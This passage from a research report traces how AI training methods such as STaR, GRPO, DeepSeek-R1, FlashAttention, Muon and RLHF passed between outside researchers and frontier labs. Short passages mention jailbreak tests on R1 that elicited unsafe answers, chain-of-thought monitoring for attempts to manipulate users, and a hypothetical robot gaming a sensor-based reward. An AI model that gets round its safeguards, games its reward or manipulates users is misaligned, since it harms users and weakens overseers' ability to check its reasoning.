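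For smaller models, Mertens and colleagues can separate shared methods from private ones. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. Shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to the savings. Microsoft had the largest company advantage, with models that used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. The field would lose the shared half if everyone stopped publishing, although some of it may come from companies copying one another without a paper.

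Mertens and colleagues and Kaplan agree that compute still matters, but Mertens and colleagues think it matters in the final training run. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. On Kaplan's account, outsiders could know every published method and still fall behind because they cannot run enough experiments to find the next one.

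## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

A reasoning model writes out a long solution before it gives an answer. Developers produce this behaviour mainly with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model when its answer is correct. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024 but did not explain how it was trained. Four months later DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model with similar scores, along with its weights and a long description of the method. This section counts both companies as frontier labs, along with Google and DeepMind. Most of DeepSeek's method built on work that was public before o1 appeared, and part of that work came from universities.

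### Learning from worked solutions

In 2022 a Google team found that a large model solves more problems if its prompt contains examples with worked steps. Asked what four £12 tickets cost with a £5 voucher, the model writes that the tickets cost £48, subtracts £5 and answers £43, instead of producing a number straight away. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called these steps a chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. With just eight worked examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM got the best result up to then on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The method changes only the prompt, so anyone with access to a good enough model could use it.

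Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned the idea into a training method. Three of the four authors worked only at Stanford, and the fourth, Yuhuai Wu, also worked at Google. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers thousands of questions and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. The researchers throw away every solution that ends in a wrong answer.
3. For questions that the model got wrong, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They keep the reasoning but remove the hint.
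4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, then start again with the improved model.

The team used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It scored 72.5 percent on a multiple-choice test of common sense, about the same as a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly (73.0 percent).

STaR is a simplified form of policy-gradient learning, which university researchers developed long before large language models existed. Ronald Williams of Northeastern University published an influential early version in 1992. A policy-gradient method makes each output more likely in proportion to its reward. If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones receive 0, only the correct solutions affect the update. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this has the same effect as the filter in step 2.

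### Rewards for steps or for answers

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, for instance when two mistakes cancel out. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, compared rewarding only the final answer with rewarding each step. The two methods produced about equally few wrong answers, and rewarding only the final answer needed less human labelling. But the models needed feedback on their steps, or a learned substitute for it, to reason correctly. With that feedback, the share of right answers that rested on faulty reasoning fell to 3.4 percent, from a previous best of 14.0 percent.

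OpenAI then published its own study of step rewards. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists that study among the public clues that OpenAI was working on reasoning, along with the company's hiring of Noam Brown, known for poker-playing AI.

### How GRPO works

Most reinforcement learning on language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017. PPO limits how far each update can move the model, which keeps training stable. It also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from any point in an answer. An answer counts as good only if its reward exceeds the prediction. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and compute.

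*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which came out seven months before o1, removed the value model. DeepSeek's replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with other answers to the same question. One update works like this:

1. **Sample.** The model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek used 64 answers for DeepSeekMath and later 16 for R1.
2. **Score.** A program or another model gives each answer a reward.
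3. **Compare.** The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. **Update.** Training makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability too far in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

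Suppose the model writes four answers and only answer A is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update pushes strongly towards A and weakly away from the other three answers. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a common setting, the push on a token in A stops once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four were right, or all four wrong, the model would learn nothing from the group, because every answer's reward would equal the average.

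GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The rewards came from a learned scoring model rather than from checking the answer. The gain was useful but far smaller than the one o1 later made.

GRPO was probably not essential to the reasoning models that followed. DeepSeek later found that GRPO did much better than PPO at PPO's usual settings, but that PPO nearly matched it after careful tuning of one setting. GRPO mainly saves memory, compute and tuning effort, so a company that didn't know about it could have trained a reasoning model with PPO.

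### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, compared with 12 percent for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and it published charts in which accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the source of the rewards or the training data.

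OpenAI also hid o1's chains of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the hope of monitoring the raw text for signs of problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. Monitoring works only if the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, so OpenAI did not want to train the chain of thought to look acceptable, but it also did not want to show users unfiltered text. Programmers who used o1 through the API paid for the hidden tokens without seeing them, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

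### An open method from a nonprofit

Two months after o1, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, published a complete account of a related method. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program gives each correct answer 10 points and each incorrect answer none, and PPO trains the model to earn more points. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length.

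Lambert and colleagues described their method as a simpler form of approaches such as STaR, and noted that others had already used it to improve maths skills alone. They extended it to the training of a general assistant. They also tried adding the score from a learned reward model, but found that the check worked better without it. In a later run on the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, this stage of training raised the score on MATH from 59.9 to 67.3 percent. This stage took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 11,800 GPU-hours.

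Before DeepSeek released R1, Tülu 3 published the central idea, with code and data: reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. It was not a rival to o1, and its answers in training could run to only 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek later allowed R1 tens of thousands. The Allen Institute for AI could do this work because Meta had published Llama's weights, so the institute did not have to pay to pretrain a model with 405 billion parameters.

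### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models built on the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3. They trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with GRPO, without the usual fine-tuning on human examples first. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the right tags. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. After 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers, its accuracy on AIME had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

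The model's answers also grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had developed its own strategies, and described an "aha moment" after about step 8,000, when "wait" suddenly became frequent. Part of the change came from a higher limit on answer length, which the team doubled to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. DeepSeek attributes a jump in accuracy and length at that point to the new limit.

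R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand solutions that people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a readable style.
2. Reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems for which the team had kept only the model's correct answers. This is close to STaR's filter.
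4. More reinforcement learning, which combined the automatic checks with learned scores for helpfulness and safety, much as in learning from human preferences.

The table compares both models with the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it could not easily reach OpenAI's API from China.

| Test | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 79.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
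| MATH-500 (maths) | 96.4% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.7% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 2,061 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 47.0% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in maths and competitive programming but had far less factual knowledge, which depends more on pretraining. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1 was trained, R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.0, so R1's maths result does not seem to come from memorized test questions.

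DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller open models on the 800,000 examples. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series, then scored 72.6 percent on AIME. The same base model reached only 47.0 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. R1's weights and outputs may therefore have been more useful than its training method to outside researchers with modest budgets.

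### Corrections from other groups

Other researchers began changing GRPO within months. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes how Liu and colleagues, from Sea and two Singaporean universities, corrected DeepSeek's original formula by removing two divisions.

One of these divides an answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a push per token only a tenth as strong as a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. The other divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each correct answer when eight are correct. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5.

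*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *AgentMath* (2025) both adopted DAPO, a revision from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DAPO drops the penalty for drifting from the earlier model because it discourages the model from trying new approaches. It also skips groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. And it raises the upper clipping limit, which helps unlikely tokens. Under a limit of 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 1 percent once it reaches 1.2 percent, while a token at 50 percent can rise to 60 percent. *Reasoning Curriculum* also rewards only correctness, since rewards for format, which DeepSeek had used, can hinder exploration.

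The core of the method is still in use. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (May 2026) starts from GRPO with an automatic check of the answer, though without the penalty. *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said then that almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year might have drawn on R1 in some way, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a referee for the paper, said that other labs' replication attempts suggested the recipe worked without any copying from OpenAI.

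Nobody outside OpenAI could correct o1's method in this way. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, contrasted OpenAI with DeepSeek, which "basically showed its hand" so that others could check and improve its algorithms.

### How much OpenAI's secrecy delayed rivals

DeepSeek's quick response had at least three sources: earlier published work, hints from o1 itself, and the company's own compute.

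PPO, chain-of-thought prompting, STaR and GRPO were all public before September 2024, and DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek also reports a run on a 7-billion-parameter maths model that raised AIME accuracy to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard version. Guo and colleagues place this work "prior to the launch" of o1, which could mean that they did the training before the launch or only that the starting model came out before it. If the training came first, DeepSeek was pursuing the same approach independently.

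The most useful hint from o1 was probably that the approach worked at all. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has made a breakthrough, others know that it is possible and try to repeat it. OpenAI's charts also indicated that more reinforcement learning would keep improving results. A company deciding whether to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a long training run would have found that very valuable.

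Copying o1's reasoning is a less likely explanation. In January 2025, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers from OpenAI models. But that data ends in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, and OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning after its release. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot be certain.

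DeepSeek's compute mattered more than headlines about a cheap model suggested. Training R1-Zero took 512 of NVIDIA's H800 chips for 198 hours. The R1 project used 147,000 GPU-hours in all, which DeepSeek values at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes earlier experiments on smaller models and the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10^24 operations and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

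The base model seems to have been decisive. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. Large gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. The later success with a 7-billion-parameter maths model shows that size is not the only factor, but a university group that tried the obvious experiment on a small model in 2024 could easily have concluded that the method did not work.

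It is hard to say how much secrecy extended OpenAI's lead. Cloutier and colleagues combined several benchmarks into one score and found R1 12.1 points behind o1 at R1's release. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1's debut, but by then OpenAI and Google had better models. Secrecy cannot explain the whole delay, because DeepSeek released R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, only in December 2024. R1 could probably not have appeared much earlier even if OpenAI had published everything.

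OpenAI's secrecy about o1's method did not hold back DeepSeek, a well-resourced competitor, for long, because the earlier research was already public. To slow DeepSeek much more, Google, Stanford and OpenAI would have had to withhold papers years earlier, before anyone knew where they would lead. The secrecy probably held back groups without a strong base model more than it held back DeepSeek. DeepSeek's release of R1 then gave those groups the recipe, the weights and fully readable chains of thought.

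Releasing R1's weights also created a safety risk. DeepSeek tested the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9 percent of the time without the company's external filter and 4.3 percent with it, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. This risk is a reason to keep weights private, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold an algorithm, which helps only people who already have a capable model and the compute to train it.

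## FlashAttention and Muon

Outside researchers created two methods that AI developers have since used in very large training runs. FlashAttention, from a group based mainly at Stanford, speeds up attention by moving less data inside a chip. Muon, from a loose team of independent and university researchers, is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Both spread quickly, largely because anyone with one good server could check that they worked. The frontier labs in this case are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models).

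### Attention without the memory traffic

A GPU has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. NVIDIA's A100 has at least 40 gigabytes of main memory and only 192 kilobytes of fast memory beside each of its 108 processors, but the fast memory delivers data about ten times as quickly.

Standard attention software made poor use of this. It scored every pair of words, wrote the table of scores to main memory, read it back to turn the scores into weights, wrote the weights out, and read them again to average the values. A text of 1,024 tokens needs a table of about a million scores for each attention head, and the processors spent much of their time waiting for data to move to and from memory. Researchers had proposed many approximate attention methods that skip some comparisons, but these often ran no faster, because they reduced arithmetic and the delay came mainly from memory access.

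*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the calculation exact but changes the order of the work. Its method, tiling, splits the table into blocks small enough for the fast memory and never writes out the full table. This is difficult because the weights must add up to one, so the first word's weight depends on the last word's score. A running total solves this. Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier transformer example, and the values to average are 10, 20 and 30. Each weight is proportional to e raised to its score, or 7.39, 2.72 and 1.

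1. The chip loads the first two words. Their total is 10.11 and their weighted average is 12.69.
2. It keeps those two numbers and discards the scores.
3. It loads the third word. The total becomes 11.11, and the average becomes (10.11 × 12.69 + 1 × 30) / 11.11 = 14.25.

Calculating all three words at once gives the same answer. (The real algorithm also tracks the largest score so far, so that the exponentials don't overflow.)

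Training needs the attention weights a second time, to work out how to change the model. FlashAttention recomputes them block by block instead of storing them. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, this increased the arithmetic by 13 percent but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

The saving for a whole training run is smaller because attention is only part of the computation. The table gives training times on eight A100s for FlashAttention and two widely used alternatives.

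| Model | Hugging Face | NVIDIA's Megatron-LM | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 days | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 days | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |

Dao and colleagues also trained BERT to a set accuracy in 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 for the NVIDIA software that held the record on a standard industry benchmark. The extra memory FlashAttention needs grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square, so they could train GPT-2 small on passages four times as long and still finish sooner than Megatron-LM did on the shorter ones.

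The work was academic but drew on company research. The code started from an NVIDIA implementation, and Dao and colleagues thanked Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, two Google researchers who had already published a way to compute attention in less memory. Barnett estimates that the experiments used about 6 × 10^20 operations, on hardware equivalent to eight A100s.

Dao has kept improving the method. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the original FlashAttention achieved a two- to threefold gain over ordinary PyTorch software, and FlashAttention-2 divided the work better among a GPU's processors. In 2024, Dao and co-authors at companies including Meta and NVIDIA adapted the method to the newer H100 chip in FlashAttention-3.

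### How Muon changes the weights

After each batch of text, training calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Most developers of large models used AdamW, which averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight separately. Muon also keeps a running sum of gradients, called the momentum, but treats each table of weights as a single matrix.

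Suppose the momentum for a small table has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). This matrix is a mixture of two patterns:

M = 9 × [½ ½; ½ ½] + 1 × [½ −½; −½ ½]

The first pattern pushes all four weights the same way, and the second pushes the diagonal weights up and the others down. Their strengths, 9 and 1, are the matrix's singular values. Orthogonalizing the matrix sets both strengths to 1 and keeps the patterns the same, so the update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If M were the first gradient, Adam would divide each entry by its own size and get four ones, losing the second pattern.

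Keller Jordan, who led the work on Muon, and his collaborators noticed that a few patterns dominate the updates in real transformers. They speculated that the weak patterns matter for learning. The main justification for orthogonalizing the updates is still that it works.

Finding the patterns exactly would take far too long in a real model, so Muon approximates the result with a Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries (9.06 in this example) to get X. Then it applies this formula five times, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped:

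X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each round keeps the patterns and replaces a strength s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

| Round | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The strengths start at a ratio of nine to one and end up nearly equal. The final matrix has 0.73 on the diagonal and −0.02 elsewhere, which is close to the exact answer apart from its overall size. The strengths never settle at 1 because Jordan's team chose coefficients that raise small strengths quickly. They found that strengths between about 0.7 and 1.3 did no harm.

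The idea predates Muon. David Carlson and colleagues orthogonalized gradients in 2015, but without momentum. Shampoo, an optimizer that Google researchers published in 2018, reduces to the same update without its memory of past gradients. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues combined orthogonalized gradients with momentum in 2022, but a well-tuned older method still outperformed theirs in their best experiments, and the paper attracted little notice. Jordan's team applied the momentum before orthogonalizing and used the faster iteration.

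### A race to train a small model

Muon became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In October 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon improved the record by 35 percent. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon. The blogger varunneal reports that competitors have since brought the time down from 45 minutes to about 2.2, partly by refining the optimizer.

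Jordan prefers contests to papers as evidence, because papers on new optimizers often compare them with a badly tuned AdamW. In a contest, a new optimizer has to beat the previous record, which other people have already tried hard to improve. Muon takes slightly longer per step than AdamW, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much from each step could take the record by switching back. *Muon optimizer*, Jordan's public code, reports a gain of more than 30 percent in learning per example for less than 3 percent extra time.

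Larger tests still needed fairly little computing. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to the level of the largest GPT-2 took 10 hours on eight H100s with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. Yuchen Jin, a collaborator, supplied most of the computing. Jordan's team said they did not know whether Muon would work with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or how to split the iteration across a large cluster.

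### What had to change for large runs

Moonshot answered much of this four months after the speed record, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025). The paper found that Muon's advantage shrank in longer runs because some weights kept growing. Adding weight decay solved the problem in a test with 800 million parameters. Users of the public code were making the same correction at about the same time.

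Liu and colleagues also corrected the size of the updates. A typical entry of an orthogonalized matrix is 1 divided by the square root of the matrix's longer side. That is 0.71 for the two-by-two example but 0.011 for a matrix with a side of 8,192, so large matrices learned too slowly. They multiplied by that square root and then by 0.2, which makes the updates about as large as AdamW's and lets developers keep the settings they already tuned for AdamW.

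The third change was to the software. ZeRO's slicing suits AdamW, which handles each weight separately, but Muon needs the whole matrix. In Moonshot's version, the chips gather the full matrix, run the iteration, and keep only their own slices.

Across five models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's operations to reach the same loss. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, and compared it after 1.2 trillion tokens with an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW. Moonlight scored higher on a programming test (37.2 versus 29.3) and on competition maths (19.8 versus 16.1). The two models scored about the same on general knowledge, and Moonlight did slightly worse on one reasoning test.

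Muon may save less than half the compute in bigger runs. In Moonshot's own fitted curves, AdamW's loss falls slightly faster with compute than Muon's (the exponents are 0.054 and 0.052), so Muon's advantage would shrink as runs grow if that small difference is real. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* (2025) found that the speed-up over a well-tuned AdamW fell from 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), which tested NVIDIA's Nemotron models in runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 operations, found that Muon matched or beat AdamW and kept improving with larger batches when AdamW did not. Larger batches let a developer use more chips at once, so Muon could be worth using in a big run even if it saves few operations.

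In trillion-parameter models, attention scores in some heads can also grow until training becomes unstable. Moonshot added QK-Clip to address this in Kimi K2, in July 2025. After each update, QK-Clip checks the largest score in each head and shrinks the query and key tables if it exceeds a limit. If the limit were 100 and the largest score 400, halving both tables would bring it back to 100. *DriveZero* (2026), a project on self-driving cars, later borrowed the method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a network that avoids the need for clipping by normalizing the queries and keys directly. Muon trains most of that network, and AdamW trains the rest, such as the input and output layers.

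Splitting Muon across chips remains awkward. Jordan's team estimated that the iteration would add only 0.5 percent to the arithmetic of training the largest Llama 3, multiplying five rounds by a model width of 16,384 and dividing by 16 million tokens per batch. *Dion* (2025) objects that this assumes no chip repeats another's work, and Moonshot's software could not avoid such repetition. *Dion3* (2026) credits Moonshot's success partly to luck, because the software of the time happened to store data in a layout that suited Muon, and Kimi K2 consists mostly of small matrices.

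### Which large models use them

Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, collected the published recipes of large open models. The table combines those figures with Moonlight's.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | Moonshot | 16 billion | 5.7 trillion |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | 355 billion | 22 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
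| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion |

*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and GLM-5 as other models trained with Muon. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, also used Muon to train its Inkling model. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW before switching to Muon.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use Muon for their current models. OpenAI has confirmed using FlashAttention for its open-weight gpt-oss models, whose model card reports that the method reduced memory use and sped up training.

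### Where the authors went

When FlashAttention came out, its authors all worked at universities. Tri Dao has since become a professor at Princeton and chief scientist of Together AI, a company that sells computing for open models. Christopher Ré, another author, co-founded the company. FlashAttention still counts as outside research, since Together AI is not a frontier lab.

Credit for Muon depends more on the rule used. Jordan joined OpenAI around the end of 2024, and Jeremy Bernstein, who helped with the theory while at MIT, later went to Thinking Machines. A count by current employer would give much of the credit to OpenAI, the same error that OpenAlex made with AlexNet. A count of papers would be even less accurate, because Jordan's team published Muon as a web post with code. Such a post barely registers in a bibliography, while Moonshot's paper about Muon is counted.

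People also brought ideas into Moonshot. Jianlin Su, the second author of Moonshot's Muon paper, had earlier invented RoPE at Zhuiyi. Under the three-stage scheme, outsiders first published Muon and Moonshot demonstrated it at scale. FlashAttention is an exact method, so it hardly needed a separate demonstration.

### Why adoption was quick

Muon set a training speed record and, nine months later, was used to train a trillion-parameter model. It probably spread so fast mainly because it was quick to test. FlashAttention is an exact method, so an engineer can check it with a short timing test. Muon changes the trained model, so testing it requires a training run, but a small run shows the difference within minutes.

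Both teams also released working code, and each method replaces only one part of the training software. Moonshot published its distributed version of Muon and its intermediate checkpoints. PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks, now includes Muon and lets the user choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's. DeepSeek adopted Moonshot's weight decay and rescaling for V4, which was easier because Moonshot had published them.

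The fate of Tuddenham's paper suggests that publishing the idea isn't enough to get it adopted. Developers spend billions of dollars on training and have a strong incentive to switch to a better optimizer, but many methods billed as better than AdamW had disappointed them. Muon added a result that sceptics had publicly tried and failed to overturn.

Outsiders can keep refining such methods at modest cost. Apte, who works at the bank JPMorganChase, reduced Muon's weight decay as the learning rate fell, and reached the same loss in about 30 percent fewer steps with a model of 932 million parameters on eight A100s. Thinking Machines reported that a similar rule kept the weights stable in Inkling. (Aaron Defazio had proposed the rule earlier, for a different reason.)

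Speed contests, like other small tests, can miss methods that help only at scale. They also suit AI agents. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open AI tools, had agents make about 10,000 runs in an optimizer contest, using roughly 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. An outsider could rent that much computing for tens of thousands of dollars, but a frontier lab could do the same every day.

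### Did closed labs already have equivalents?

Most companies using NVIDIA chips probably had no private equivalent of FlashAttention before it was released, since even NVIDIA's own record-setting software was slower. Google is the most likely exception. It had Rabe and Staats's work, and it trains on its own chips and writes its own software for them.

A private equivalent of Muon is much more plausible. Google had worked on Shampoo for years and published a version for large-scale training in 2020, so it could have reached a similar method by itself. OpenAI hired Jordan, which shows interest in the work but is weak evidence about whether OpenAI already had an equivalent. A lab might want Jordan because it lacked such an optimizer or because it wanted to improve one it already had.

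Even if every closed lab already had something like Muon, the public version mattered to Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which now train some of the strongest open models with it. Stricter secrecy inside the closed labs would not have prevented this, because Jordan's team needed only a public model design, a public dataset and a few GPUs to develop Muon.

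## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known method from alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people prefer. University researchers published its main ideas between 2008 and 2012 and tested them on small problems. OpenAI and DeepMind made the method work with deep neural networks, and OpenAI and Anthropic used it to turn language models into assistants. In 2023 a Stanford team found a much simpler way to do the same training. The frontier labs in this case are OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek.

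### Learning from a human judge

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, such as the score in a video game, but for many useful tasks nobody can write down a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. A programmer could reward some measurement from the robot's sensors, but the robot might then maximize the measurement and ruin the eggs. A person watching the robot can easily judge whether it did the job.

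*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), from the University of Texas at Austin, proposed training software directly on such judgments. A person watches a program and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict the person's response to each possible action and takes the one it predicts the person will approve of most.

Human feedback made early learning much faster but did not lead to the best final play. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines on average. Three of the four other methods tested learned nothing in their first 100 games, but after thousands of games the best of the four cleared more than half a million lines.

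Other researchers asked people to compare two examples of behaviour instead of scoring one. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. But Akrour's group worked on small problems and relied on features a programmer had chosen, and Wilson's group tested its method with simulated people.

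### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the hand-chosen features with deep neural networks. While a program practised a task, people compared pairs of video clips of its behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which clip they would choose. The program tried to maximize the reward this model predicted. People took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one or two seconds long.

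On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The method beat one standard algorithm at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

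People had to keep judging throughout training. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for a day on one rented GPU, plus about $36 for labour at the American minimum wage. Many university groups could have afforded that, so the labs' advantage was probably their skill in deep reinforcement learning.

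### From one comparison to a trained model

A developer who applies RLHF to a language model usually starts by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Three steps follow:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. **Fit a reward model.** This is usually a copy of a language model that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. Training adjusts it so that the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b equals σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The formula comes from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.
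3. **Optimize the language model.** Reinforcement learning makes high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The full reward for an answer is r − β × ln(π / π₀), where π is the probability that the current model writes the answer, π₀ is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

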